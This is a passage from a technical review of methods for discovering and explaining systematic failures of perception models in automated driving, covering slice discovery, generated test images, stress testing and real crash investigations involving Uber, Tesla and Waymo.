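Later methods analyse the passed tests as well as the failures. DOMINO and SVM-FD use embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, while Spotlight uses the final layers of the tested network itself. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) compares all three on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 human-labelled attributes. The tested network had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it failed on 5.6% of them. The human labels showed that hats were the main problem, with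 an error rate of 69% among women in hats.

A high error rate in a slice doesn't guarantee a useful description. DOMINO put 64% of all the misses into its top slice and described it with phrases such as "a photo of the vocalist person". Spotlight's top slice had an error rate of 92% but no description. SVM-FD described the problem best, with "a photo of a person wearing a hat", but it missed the higher error rate among women.

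Singh, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery and Assessment of Interpretable Systematic Errors in Semantic Segmentation*, tried to find patterns in driving images without using any human labels. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. Their method cuts out each region that the network labelled "person" and runs a separate detector on it. If the detector finds no person, the region becomes a suspected error. A captioning model then describes the region and its three nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. The region counts as a systematic error if

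$$\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 - \sigma_3 \ge 0.35$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the similarity between the region's caption and the neighbours' images, $\sigma_2$ is its similarity to the neighbours' captions, and $\sigma_3$ is its similarity to a phrase describing a person. A high total means that the neighbours show the same thing and that the thing isn't a person.

On BDD100k, a large set of dash-cam images from North America, two networks repeatedly labelled snow and cars as people, and car parts and other metal objects as bicycles. For one network, human evaluators agreed with the method's verdicts in 95.2% of "person" cases and 80.7% of "bicycle" cases. For the other, they agreed in 89.6% and 69.0%. The evaluators also saw that some captions were wrong about the cause, such as those that attributed reflections on car bonnets to water.

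These percentages cover only the regions that reached the final step. In the earlier step, the separate detectors were right only 49% to 75% of the time about whether a region was an error. The method also covers only regions that the network labelled "person" or "bicycle". If the network gives 20 patches of snow one of these labels, they form the same group whether the images contain 40 patches of snow or 100,000.

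Singh and colleagues' results on a second dataset are another reason for caution. Because the networks had been trained on BDD100k, the researchers also tested them on ACDC, a set of 4,006 images taken in fog, snow, rain and darkness. The evaluators found only random errors there. If the networks confused snow with people, they should have done so more often on a dataset with so much snow. Perhaps only certain shapes or heaps of snow cause the confusion, in which case "snow" is too broad a name for the pattern.

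### Starting from conditions that already have names

A description of the operational design domain (ODD) already lists conditions in words, so an engineer can search those directly. This is the main method of Gannamaneni and colleagues. They cropped the pedestrians out of driving images and had CLIP assign attributes to each one, such as adult or young, bright or dark clothing, and blurry or not. An algorithm called SliceLine then ranked all single attributes and pairs by

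$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\,\frac{e_S - e}{e} - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{N-n}{n}$$

where $e_S$ is the error rate in the slice, $e$ is the overall rate, $n$ of the $N$ pedestrians are in the slice, and $\alpha$ is 0.95. The second term penalises small slices. To score above zero, a slice with 10% of the pedestrians needs an error rate about 1.5 times the average, and a slice with 1% needs about 6.2 times.

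CLIP often assigns the wrong attribute, which mixes the two groups and hides differences between them. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 crops per attribute by hand and used the results to correct the error rates. Suppose a share $p$ of the "sharp" labels and a share $q$ of the "blurry" labels are right, and the observed error rates in the two groups are $r_1$ and $r_0$. The corrected rate for sharp pedestrians is then

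$$\hat{e} = \frac{q\,r_1 - (1-p)\,r_0}{p+q-1}$$

The correction worked well on CelebA. For women in hats, it raised the error rate from the observed 38% to 61%, much closer to the true 69%.

The driving results are less convincing. All five of the weakest slices for a detector on BDD100k include the attribute "not blurry". The worst consists of sharp but partly hidden pedestrians, with a corrected error rate of 22.1%, compared with 5.7% overall. Sharpness seems unlikely to make pedestrians harder to detect. Only 48% of CLIP's "not blurry" labels and 71% of its "blurry" labels were right, so the denominator in the correction formula is 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, and the formula multiplies any observed difference between the groups by more than five. With only 60 crops per label, the denominator has a standard error of about 0.09, and the true multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 50.

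The formula also assumes that the detector's errors don't depend on whether CLIP labelled the pedestrian correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that they sometimes do. Dark or cluttered crops probably confuse both models. The most believable part of the worst slice's description is that the pedestrians are partly hidden, because that label comes from the dataset and not from CLIP.

In railway images, the worst slice contains young people with dark skin. The paper gives its error rate as 100%, but also puts that rate 46 points above the 64% average, which would make it 110%. Evidently the formula returned this impossible value and someone capped it at 100%.

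On Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes, all five of the weakest slices include dark skin. The corrected error rate for this attribute alone is 5.9%, compared with 1.5% overall. If the detector misses people because of their skin colour, the problem is serious. But only 55% of CLIP's "dark" labels were right, and people in shade may also have received the label. Human labels would show whether the difference is real, and a test that changes only the lighting would show whether shade explains it.

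### Patterns that appear by chance

A longer list of attributes covers more possible causes but also produces more coincidences. With 40 yes/no attributes, there are 780 pairs, each with four combinations of values, which makes 3,120 slices. Even if none of the attributes affects the detector, about 5% of the slices, or 156, will look weak at the 5% significance level.

Some of these coincidences look impressive. Suppose the detector misses 5% of objects overall and a slice contains 50 objects. Six misses give the slice a miss rate of 12%, more than double the average, and are enough to be statistically significant at the 5% level. An engineer who looks through the six images will probably find an explanation that fits.

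The simplest remedy is to divide the significance level by the number of slices. With 3,120 slices, a slice of 50 objects then needs at least 12 misses, a rate of 24%. This removes nearly all the coincidences, but it also hides most real weaknesses where the true miss rate is 15%. When more data is available, it is better to pick candidates with a loose test and then test them on new images. Of the 156 coincidences, only about eight would look weak a second time.

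### Writing the hypothesis first

Some failures take a whole sentence to describe. The tags "bicycle" and "occluded" don't show that a person is standing in front of the bicycle, and no pair of tags describes a dumpster that looks like a truck. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts with hypotheses in ordinary language. A language model reads a description of the task and lists conditions that are likely to cause errors. A vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, then describes marked regions in a sample of the images. The language model turns details that recur in these descriptions into further hypotheses.

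The vision-language model then looks at each object, marked by a box, and answers yes or no to whether it fits the hypothesis. The method uses the raw scores $z$ for the two answers to compute a match score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, objects with higher match scores should have more errors. The method sorts the objects with scores above 0.5, moves a window along them, fits a straight line to the errors in each window and keeps the steepest slope. It accepts the hypothesis if that slope exceeds 0.2. It rejected "very distant cars" because the errors showed no consistent trend. It could neither accept nor reject "cars occluded severely by trees" because there were too few examples.

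Taking the steepest slope makes the test easy to pass by luck, because a window may contain as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and the detector misses only the last one, the slope is 2.0, ten times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried a rank correlation with a significance test and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false patterns among the accepted ones. This alternative did about as well (an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.77) and protects better against coincidences.

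To evaluate the method, they built a benchmark called GESD from about 12,000 images, including 3,769 from the driving dataset KITTI. They pooled the errors of four detectors, and three computer vision researchers defined 21 failure patterns for detection and another 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to the patterns.

The main measure is precision at 10, the share of a method's ten best matches for a pattern that really belong to that pattern. GH-ESD scored 0.73, and HiBug2, which searches combinations of tags, scored 0.63. GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses covered 90% of the researchers' patterns, and 74% of the hypotheses matched one. HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations that covered 71% of the patterns, and 36% of the combinations matched one.

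These scores probably overstate how well the method would work on a new detector. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside the defined patterns with the correct answer, which removed the random errors that produce coincidental patterns in practice. The same language model generated GH-ESD's hypotheses and scored whether they matched the researchers' patterns. Hypotheses from the task description alone scored 0.62, while those from the images alone scored 0.21, so most of the success came from general knowledge about what makes objects hard to see. An experienced engineer could have guessed many of these patterns, and the method seems much weaker at finding patterns specific to a dataset.

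The three recent methods have different blind spots:

| Method | Source of the descriptions | Errors covered | Compares failures with passes? | Can propose a condition nobody listed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gannamaneni and colleagues | ODD attributes, assigned by CLIP | Missed pedestrians | Yes | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Sentences from a language model | Missed objects and false detections | Yes | Yes |
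| Singh and colleagues | Captions of suspected errors | Regions wrongly labelled as people or bicycles | No | Yes |

The fixed list is the natural starting point for a safety case that has to cover a stated ODD, provided that people check the labels. The other two are more useful for finding conditions that the people who wrote the ODD forgot.

### What people conclude from a slice

Researchers often judge a slice by whether its images seem to belong together. Johnson and colleagues tested whether this is a good guide. They ran DOMINO and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on a detector for everyday objects. Fifteen people looked at slices of 20 images each, described where they thought the detector failed, and marked the images that fit their description. Some slices were random samples of missed objects, included for comparison. The study produced 180 hypotheses.

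For each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to find other images that matched its wording, checked up to 40 of them by eye and measured the detector's accuracy. Slice discovery helped at least a little, since people who saw slices from the two algorithms were more likely to write a correct hypothesis than those who saw random misses.

The number of images that fit a description was not significantly associated with whether the description was correct. For example, twenty missed stop signs may all stand in snow while the detector finds thousands of other snowy stop signs. The real cause might be snow stuck to the face of the sign. Different people also often described the same slice differently, so it would be sensible to have at least two people describe each slice independently and to test each description.

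With only 40 images per hypothesis, some of the verdicts must also be wrong. If the detector finds 70% of objects, a comparison between 40 matching images and the study's 100 reference images has a margin of error of about 17 points, so a measured gap of 20 points is barely distinguishable from no gap.

### When a search chose the failures

All three recent methods used existing photographs, which nobody had selected to make the tested model fail. A batch of adversarial failures is harder to interpret because the search algorithm influences what the images have in common. Zhang and colleagues warn that slice discovery depends on the coverage and bias of its dataset, and an adversarial search is designed to produce a biased dataset.

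Many search algorithms produce large families of similar images. Suppose an algorithm starts from 20 photographs and makes 50 failures from each. Fourteen of the 20 photographs show a parked van, compared with half of the photographs in the full dataset. A clustering algorithm then finds vans in 700 of the 1,000 failures, when 500 would be expected. If the failures were independent, this result would be more than 12 standard deviations above the expected count. But there are only 20 independent photographs, and the probability that at least 14 of them would show a van by chance is about 6%.

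The clusters also depend on how the search changes the images. A pixel attack may barely change an image's CLIP embedding, so the clusters mostly reflect the content of the original photographs. HUDD's heatmaps come from inside the tested network and are more likely to reflect the attack, but clustering them may then group images by the direction in which the attack pushed them. In both cases, the clusters can be tight and easy to describe without identifying any condition that makes the detector fail.

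An engineer can guard against this by saving every image the search tried, including the passes, and by counting starting photographs instead of failures. Drawing a random sample from the same search space also helps, as does running a second search with a different algorithm and different starting photographs. If the detector is weak on parked vans, they should raise the failure rate in the random sample too.

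### Changing one attribute at a time

A pattern that holds on new images may still not be the cause of the failures. If white trailers are more common on bright motorways, for example, the engineer has to change the trailer and keep the motorway the same to test whether the trailer is the cause.

*Identification of Fine-grained Systematic Errors via Controlled Scene Generation* (Boreiko, Hein and Metzen, 2024) presents a system for this kind of test. The system places cars on an overhead map and calculates where each would appear in the camera image and from what angle. A diffusion model then generates the road and surroundings around the cars. The user can set each car's position, angle, type, colour and size, and choose the background with a text prompt.

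They generated 1,200 scenes with two cars and rendered each one nine times from different random seeds. For each version, they took the detector's highest confidence in a correctly placed "car" box. They then took the median over the nine versions, so that a single strange background can't determine the result. Subtracting the median from 1 gives a weakness score, which the table shows as a percentage next to each detector's AP on ordinary photographs. Both measures use an overlap threshold of 0.5.

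| Detector | AP on ordinary photographs | Weakness score |
|---|---|---|
| FasterRCNN2 | 67.4% | 11.2% |
| RT-DETR-l | 70.6% | 17.6% |
| YOLOv5x6 | 72.0% | 31.5% |
| YOLOv8n | 52.4% | 43.2% |
| YOLOv5n | 45.2% | 49.5% |

YOLOv5x6 has the highest AP but does much worse than two other detectors on the generated scenes. Part of the difference may come from the measure, since a detector that gives low confidence to everything gets a high weakness score even if it misses no extra cars. Comparisons within one detector avoid this problem. For FasterRCNN2, the weakness score was 14.6% for sports cars and 7.3% for coupés. Sports cars were the hardest type for four of the five detectors.

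The most useful results for explaining failures come from small changes to single scenes. In one scene, YOLOv5n gave a partly hidden blue car a 32% probability of being a car, and hiding slightly more of it reduced this to 0%. In another, FasterRCNN2 classified a black sports car behind a green SUV as a boat. Uncovering more of the car fixed the error, as did changing only its colour. These are selected examples, so they show that colour can matter but not how often it does. The prompt for the second scene also placed the cars near a lake, which may have made "boat" more likely, so an engineer would have to vary the lake too.

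To check whether such results apply to real photographs, Boreiko and colleagues cut cars out of real images and slid one in front of another, producing 600 frames. More overlap affected the detectors in much the same order as in the generated scenes, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. This supports the findings about occlusion in side views but provides no evidence about colour, weather or car type.

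An engineer can edit a photograph instead of building a scene from scratch. An edited version that differs from the original in one respect is called a counterfactual. Gannamaneni and colleagues suggest counterfactual analysis as a way to separate causes from correlations in small slices. The earlier experiments on repainting the vehicle ahead, which used blue cars as the control, are an example from driving.

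A control is just as important when an edit removes a failure. Many searches stop as soon as the detector's confidence falls below the threshold, so the failures they find are just below it, and almost any change to the image may reverse them. Suppose a detector misses the truck in 40 of 200 photographs with glare. After an edit that removes the glare, it finds 30 of the 40 (75%) but misses six trucks that it had found before. After a control edit that repaints the sky with the same glare, it finds 12 of the 40 and misses eight others. Across all 200 photographs, the detector misses 16 trucks without glare and 36 after the control edit. Removing the glare therefore prevented about 20 misses, fewer than the 30 recovered trucks suggest. An engineer who edited only the 40 failures would not have seen the new misses.

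### When two conditions cause a failure only together

Changing one attribute at a time can still give the wrong answer. Suppose an engineer measures how often a detector misses a trailer in four otherwise matched sets of scenes:

| | No glare | Glare |
|---|---|---|
| Trailer of another colour | 4% | 6% |
| White trailer | 5% | 45% |

Glare alone adds two percentage points, and a white trailer alone adds one. If the effects simply added up, the detector would miss 7% of white trailers in glare. It misses 45%, so 38 points come from the combination:

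$$45 - 6 - 5 + 4 = 38$$

An engineer who changes one condition at a time will reach different conclusions from different starting scenes. If the scene has both conditions, removing the glare cuts the miss rate from 45% to 5%, and repainting the trailer instead cuts it to 6%, so either one can look like the whole explanation. If the scene has neither condition, adding just one seems to make little difference. The engineer needs to test all four combinations to see that the miss rate is high only when both conditions are present.

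Slice discovery can easily miss such a pattern. Suppose 10% of scenes have glare, 5% of trailers are white, and the two are independent. The miss rate is then about 4.4% overall, 8% in glare and 9% for white trailers, so a search over single attributes finds two mild weaknesses. The combination makes up 0.5% of the scenes, and SliceLine, with the settings Gannamaneni and colleagues used, discards slices smaller than 1% of the data. Even without that limit, this slice would have a negative score. A method like GH-ESD could find it if the language model's output happened to include "white trailer in glare" and the dataset contained enough examples.

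Once someone has proposed the combination, testing it takes relatively few scenes. With 100 scenes in each of the four sets, the margin of error on the 38 points is about 12 points. Measuring the small effect of glare alone with a margin of error of two points would take about 900 scenes in each of the two sets without a white trailer.

The combination may also have a simpler description. A white trailer in glare has little contrast with the bright sky behind it, and low contrast could be the real cause. The engineer can test this by placing a grey trailer in front of grey fog and a white trailer in glare in front of dark trees. If contrast is the cause, the detector should often miss the grey trailer and usually find the white one.

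## Why generated failures differ from those met on the road

An engineer may confirm that a detector misses white trailers in glare and still not know whether it will ever miss one in traffic. That depends on how the failing images relate to what the car's cameras will record. An image is valid if a person can still tell what it shows and the tester's label still fits. It is realistic if it looks like something a camera recorded. A crude drawing of a pedestrian, for example, is valid but not realistic. An image can also be both valid and realistic but show a scene that rarely occurs, such as a sofa in the fast lane.

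### Can a person still label the image?

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five test generators on classifiers for handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and everyday objects. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, while Sinvad and Feature Perturbations search inside a generative model. DeepJanus redraws the outline of a digit, so it couldn't be used on everyday objects. Each run started from images of a 5 and produced 100 images that the classifier got wrong, or started from images of a pizza and produced 20. The researchers showed each image to two of 220 people recruited online, who chose what it showed or answered that it showed nothing of the right kind. The researchers dropped the images on which the two disagreed.

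People accepted most of the images as valid, including 96% of the handwritten digits and 81% of the house numbers on average. But many of the accepted house numbers no longer looked like a 5. Multiplying the two shares gives a rough estimate of how many reported failures were genuine:

| Generator | House numbers that people found valid | Valid ones that still showed a 5 | Genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
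| DeepXplore | 77% | 79% | 61% |
| DLFuzz | 96% | 50% | 48% |
| Feature Perturbations | 81% | 46% | 37% |
| Sinvad | 90% | 9% | 8% |
| DeepJanus | 61% | 9% | 5% |

An engineer looking for a pattern in Sinvad's failures would mostly be studying pictures of other digits. Riccio and Tonella suggest that Sinvad does badly because it doesn't keep the generator within the range of values produced in training, as Feature Perturbations does. People would need to check VATLD's altered traffic lights in the same way.

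Some of the loss may come from the photographs themselves, which are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include a neighbouring digit. Asking people to label unaltered house numbers would show how much.

Checking thousands of images by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tested two automatic validators. Both train an autoencoder on the classifier's training images and reject any test image that it reconstructs badly. On average, they accepted 84% of the generated images, and their verdicts matched human judgments 78% of the time.

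Some of the results behind that average were very poor. On DeepXplore's handwritten digits, one validator rejected 65 of the 75 images that people accepted, and accepted all 18 that people rejected. The original digits have a completely black background, so a little grey noise makes an image unusual without making it hard to read. Some of the images that people rejected were almost entirely black or white, and an autoencoder can probably reconstruct an almost black picture easily. On pictures of everyday objects, both validators accepted everything, including pictures that people saw as a jumble of patches.

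Street scenes are more like the photographs of everyday objects than the digits, so a validator of this kind may accept almost any street scene. But if the training images contain no snow, it may reject snowy scenes as invalid, even though those are the scenes the engineer wants to test.

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) get better results by having a person label some of the images. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* describes their tool, HiL-TV, which compares each altered image with its original using 13 measures, such as the average difference between pixels. A person labels a first batch as valid or invalid, and these labels are used to train a classifier. The classifier then labels the images it can classify with high confidence. The person labels some of the others, and the classifier is retrained on those labels. With the same amount of human labelling as two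 earlier methods, HiL-TV reached an average accuracy of 97%.

Neither dataset used to test HiL-TV shows driving. One has pictures of power lines in South Korea, which an image editor altered to show rain, fog and snow. The other has small photographs of cars and other things. On the power-line pictures, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the images, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On the small photographs, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same accuracies.

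These accuracies include the images that people labelled, which count as correct. At 99% accuracy on the small photographs, all the errors fall in the 17.9% of images that the classifier labelled alone, so it got about one in 18 of those wrong.

The images that experts rejected suggest that validity is hard to define. Ghobari and colleagues give the example of a power line in snow so heavy that no expert could see whether it was damaged. The image is useless for testing a damage detector. But a car may drive into a white-out, and it then has to recognise that it can't see. An image of a white-out can therefore be an invalid test of the pedestrian detector but a valid test of the system that warns the driver about poor visibility.

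### Does the image look real, and to whom?

*Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to change the look of a driving simulator by editing each camera image as the car drives. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn". Inpainting keeps the road and repaints everything else. The third method repaints the surroundings, then lightly reworks the whole image so that the road and surroundings match.

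An automatic check compared the outline of the road before and after each edit. It rejected about 48% of the images from instruction editing, 12% from the third method and less than 1% from inpainting. Ghobari and colleagues used the same instruction editor, InstructPix2Pix, for their power lines, and 46% of those images were invalid. An engineer who uses this editor without a check should expect about half of the tests to be invalid.

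People also judged whether the road was the same in 108 pairs of images, and at least two thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs. Baresi and colleagues report that their check wrongly accepted 3% of the images, or 3 of those 87. But people found only 23 of the 87 invalid, so the check accepted about one in eight invalid images. Because it looks only at the road, it would also accept an image with two suns in the sky.

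In a second survey, people rated the realism of images that had passed the check, on a scale from 1 to 5. The third method scored highest, slightly ahead of inpainting, and instruction editing came last by a wider margin.

Baresi and colleagues then let four lane-keeping networks drive in nine edited settings, such as summer, desert and dust storm. They counted 600 failures, in which the car left its lane or hit something. Each editing method had the same number of runs, but the failures were very unevenly spread:

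| Editing method | Three convolutional networks | One vision transformer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction editing (least realistic) | 362 | 49 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 64 | 33 | 97 |
| Inpainting with reworking (most realistic) | 46 | 46 | 92 |

The least realistic method produced more than two thirds of the failures. Baresi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images may mislead the networks, but also note that these images were further from the training data. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, an engineer who ranks test generators by the number of failures they find would put the method whose images people found least convincing first. The vision transformer failed about as often with the most realistic images as with the least realistic ones, so poor realism doesn't fully explain the failures.

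The tests also left out snowy and rainy roads, because a slippery road may require different steering and the simulator would not have changed the tires' grip. This kept the tests valid but removed two of the conditions that matter most in real driving.

A network may treat a generated image differently from a photograph even when the image has a high realism score. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use patterns that people can't see. A simulator may lack the noise of a real camera sensor, and a viewer wouldn't notice. Generated data can also be inconsistent across a car's sensors. Baresi and colleagues tested a system that combines cameras and LiDAR but edited only the camera images, so in a dust storm the cameras showed dust while the LiDAR still measured clear air, which no real storm would produce.

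Simulated images can reveal real failure patterns even when their failure rates differ from those of real images. Suppose a detector misses 3% of real pedestrians at noon and 9% in low sun, while in the simulator it misses 10% and 30%. Low sun triples the miss rate in both cases, so the pattern carries over. Checking whether a pattern carries over requires real images matched to the simulated ones for each condition. Boreiko and colleagues' cut-out cars and the two real-car drives that followed experiments in CARLA provide only a little of this evidence.

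### Why a search drifts away from the road

Even perfectly realistic images can misrepresent the risk, because a typical search optimizes for failure regardless of likelihood. The failures it concentrates on may be very rare in traffic.

Suppose a search has found 100 failures. Condition B appears in 90 of them and condition A in the other 10. On the road, A appears in one frame per hundred and the detector fails on 2% of those frames. B appears in one frame per million and the detector fails half the time. The number of failures that a condition $c$ causes in $N$ frames of driving is

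$$N \times P(c) \times P(\text{fail} \mid c)$$

so the two conditions compare as follows:

| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures found by the search | 10 | 90 |
| Frames per million on the road | 10,000 | 1 |
| Failure rate | 2% | 50% |
| Failures per million frames on the road | 200 | 0.5 |

Cause A produces 400 times as many failures on the road as cause B. If these are the only two causes, an engineer who fixes B will remove 90% of the failures in the generated batch but about 0.25% of those on the road.

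B passes most of the tests for a good explanation. A person can name it, it predicts failures on new images, and removing it may well make the detector succeed. But nothing in the batch shows that B is rare.

The missing number is $P(c)$, which has to come from recordings of ordinary driving. This is easy for A, but B would take a great deal of data. At ten frames a second, ten million frames are about 278 hours of driving, and on average they contain ten frames with B. If B lasts three seconds each time, it fills 30 frames in a row, so there is a 72% chance that the 278 hours contain no example of B.

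Automatic labelling doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a million frames contain 10,000 real cases of condition A and one of condition B, and a model wrongly reports each condition in one frame per thousand. It will report about 1,000 false cases of each. This hardly matters for A, but nearly all the reported cases of B will be false.

### Rewarding likely disturbances

One remedy is to build likelihood into the objective. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable way in which a system can fail. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied it to LiDAR perception in rain. At each moment of a recorded scene, the algorithm picks a disturbance $a$ and receives the reward

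$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if perception has failed} \\ \log p(a) & \text{if the scene is still running} \\ -\alpha & \text{if the scene ends without a failure} \end{cases}$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of the disturbance and $\alpha$ is a large penalty. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among all the sequences that end in failure, the algorithm prefers the most probable one. It builds a tree of possible sequences and spends more of its time on the branches that have earned the highest rewards.

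The first test used one car turning left, and each LiDAR point on the car had a 10% chance of disappearing. Adaptive stress testing caused a failure by removing only 15 points from the front of the car at a single moment. The detector then got the car's heading wrong by almost 180 degrees, and the system predicted that the car would drive the opposite way. An adversarial attack called ISO, which removes the points that matter most to the detector, removed 112 points in total. Each extra missing point makes a sequence nine times less probable under this model, so the attack's sequence was about $10^{92}$ times less probable than the one found by adaptive stress testing.

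Delecki and colleagues ran their main experiment on 123 real scenes recorded in clear weather and simulated only the rain, which keeps the gap between simulation and reality smaller than in a fully artificial scene. The rain model removes some LiDAR points, adds errors to measured distances and creates false points where the laser hits a drop. They counted a failure when the system lost track of a vehicle or misplaced it by more than 2 metres.

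| Method | Scenes in which it found a failure | Points removed from the affected vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO attack | 69.1% | 8.1% |
| Random search, heavy rain | 25.1% | 0.047% |
| Adaptive stress testing, heavy rain | 51.2% | 0.041% |
| Random search, lighter rain | 22.1% | 0.031% |
| Adaptive stress testing, lighter rain | 31.7% | 0.027% |

The attack found the most failures but needed far larger changes to the vehicle. Adaptive stress testing beat random search with the same number of attempts, so the search itself helped. In another test, which counted only wrong predictions of where a vehicle would go, adaptive stress testing found failures in 29.3% of scenes, random search in 21.9%, and the attack in none. In one of these failures, the rain made a car in the next lane appear to turn into the test car's path when it was driving straight.

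The 51.2% figure is the share of scenes in which the algorithm found at least one failing sequence in up to 2,000 tries, so it is not the chance of a failure in heavy rain. The reward, as Delecki and colleagues describe it, also does not include how often it rains that hard.

The most probable sequence may also be atypical. Suppose the turning car has 100 LiDAR points in each frame. A typical draw from the model removes about ten of them, but the most probable draw removes none, even though that happens only about once in 38,000 frames. There are so many ways to lose ten points that together they are far more probable than the one way to lose none. For the same reason, most failures on the road could come from a large group of sequences that are each less probable than the one the algorithm returns.

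The method also leaves the failures unexplained. The algorithm could change only the rain, so finding that rain causes failures isn't a discovery. If the figures in the table are right, rain removed an average of 0.041% of a vehicle's points, which is less than one point unless the vehicle has more than about 2,400. The vehicles therefore can't have disappeared because of lost points. The cause may be the distance errors or the false points around the vehicle, and an engineer could find out by switching off each part of the rain model in turn. To learn which scenes are vulnerable, the engineer would still have to compare scenes with and without failures, for instance by the distance of the vehicles.

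### Allowing only ordinary street furniture

*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses rules instead of probabilities to keep generated scenes closer to those on real roads. Its tool, TrashFuzz, places bins, benches, trees and fire hydrants beside a simulated road, but only where official guidelines allow them. The researchers turned Singapore's rules for street works and trees, along with advice from three waste companies, into 12 conditions that a program can check. For example, a tree must stand at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and bins must be at least half a metre apart and leave the footpath clear.

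These conditions rule out most random arrangements of many objects. With one object, 56% of random placements satisfied all the conditions, but with seven objects only 1.6% did. Every arrangement that TrashFuzz produced satisfied all the conditions.

TrashFuzz is a black-box search that describes each object by its type, angle and position. It changes one object at a time, runs the simulation and measures how close the car came to breaking a traffic law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the car reached 90, the margin is 10 km/h. The next round starts from the change that had the largest effect on a margin.

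Sun and colleagues tested the Apollo driving system and found arrangements that led it to break 15 of 24 traffic laws. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to move on. In one of the more dangerous cases, an ordinary-looking group of bins overloaded the perception system, and Apollo mistook a red light for a green one.

The figure of 15 out of 24 counts laws, so it doesn't measure how often Apollo would fail on a street with bins. A street with a bench, a large bin and three smaller bins of different colours, for example, may follow the guidelines but still be rare. Photographs of real streets would give an estimate of how often such groups of objects occur, and TrashFuzz could then favour the common ones.

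The rules don't explain the failures either. A car that hesitates near a bin may have misidentified it, or it may have recognised the bin and planned too cautiously. In the red-light case, if "overloaded" means that the computer fell behind, the cause could be the number of objects rather than their appearance, and a faster computer might prevent the error. An engineer could test this by replacing the bins with the same number of benches. Five objects have only 32 subsets, so an engineer could also simulate all of them to see which objects are necessary.

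### Failures on real roads

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in 2019. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the failure of the safety driver, who was looking at her phone, to watch the road.

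This failure looks very different from most that search algorithms find. Every part of the scene was ordinary, and the car's sensors had detected Herzberg. A test that counted only missed objects would have passed the system at many moments. The system failed because it kept changing how it classified her, which no single image can show, and because it made a wrong assumption about where people cross.

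More recently, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has been investigating crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires human supervision. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the investigation began in October 2024, after a Tesla with FSD engaged killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

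Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes at length from NHTSA's findings on nine crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. FSD is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either didn't detect the problem or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. NHTSA also reports that FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. An update Tesla made after the pedestrian's death would have affected only three of the nine crashes.

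Infostart's *Bajban a Tesla önvezető álmai* (2026), a Hungarian report based on Reuters, adds that NHTSA was examining six further cases. It counts two injury crashes besides the fatal one, while a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), counts one. According to the Chinese report, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information in July 2026, with answers due by 12 August. One concerned an internal document about radar, which Tesla had stopped fitting to some of its cars in 2021.

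In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reported that a Tesla had driven through a motorway closure in California on 13 October and hit a parked police car. The article described the investigation in the present tense, so it appears to have still been open. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that it was active. Flares and flashing lights may have made the scene harder for the cameras, though nobody has established this. The earlier recall in the headline, of about two million Teslas, is therefore not evidence of a perception failure in this crash.

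In May 2025, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled about 1,200 vehicles because their software could let them hit chains, gates and similar barriers. The recall alone doesn't show that perception was at fault. A thin chain across a driveway is an ordinary object that a detector might well miss, but a car could also detect the chain and wrongly decide that it can drive on.

The FSD crashes suggest two things that a search for missed objects can overlook. First, glare and fog are common and can degrade every image for many seconds. Second, the system both missed a vehicle and gave a late warning or none. A search finds the warning failure only if the tester includes the warning in the objective and keeps images in which a person can't see the vehicle. A validity check may discard those images.

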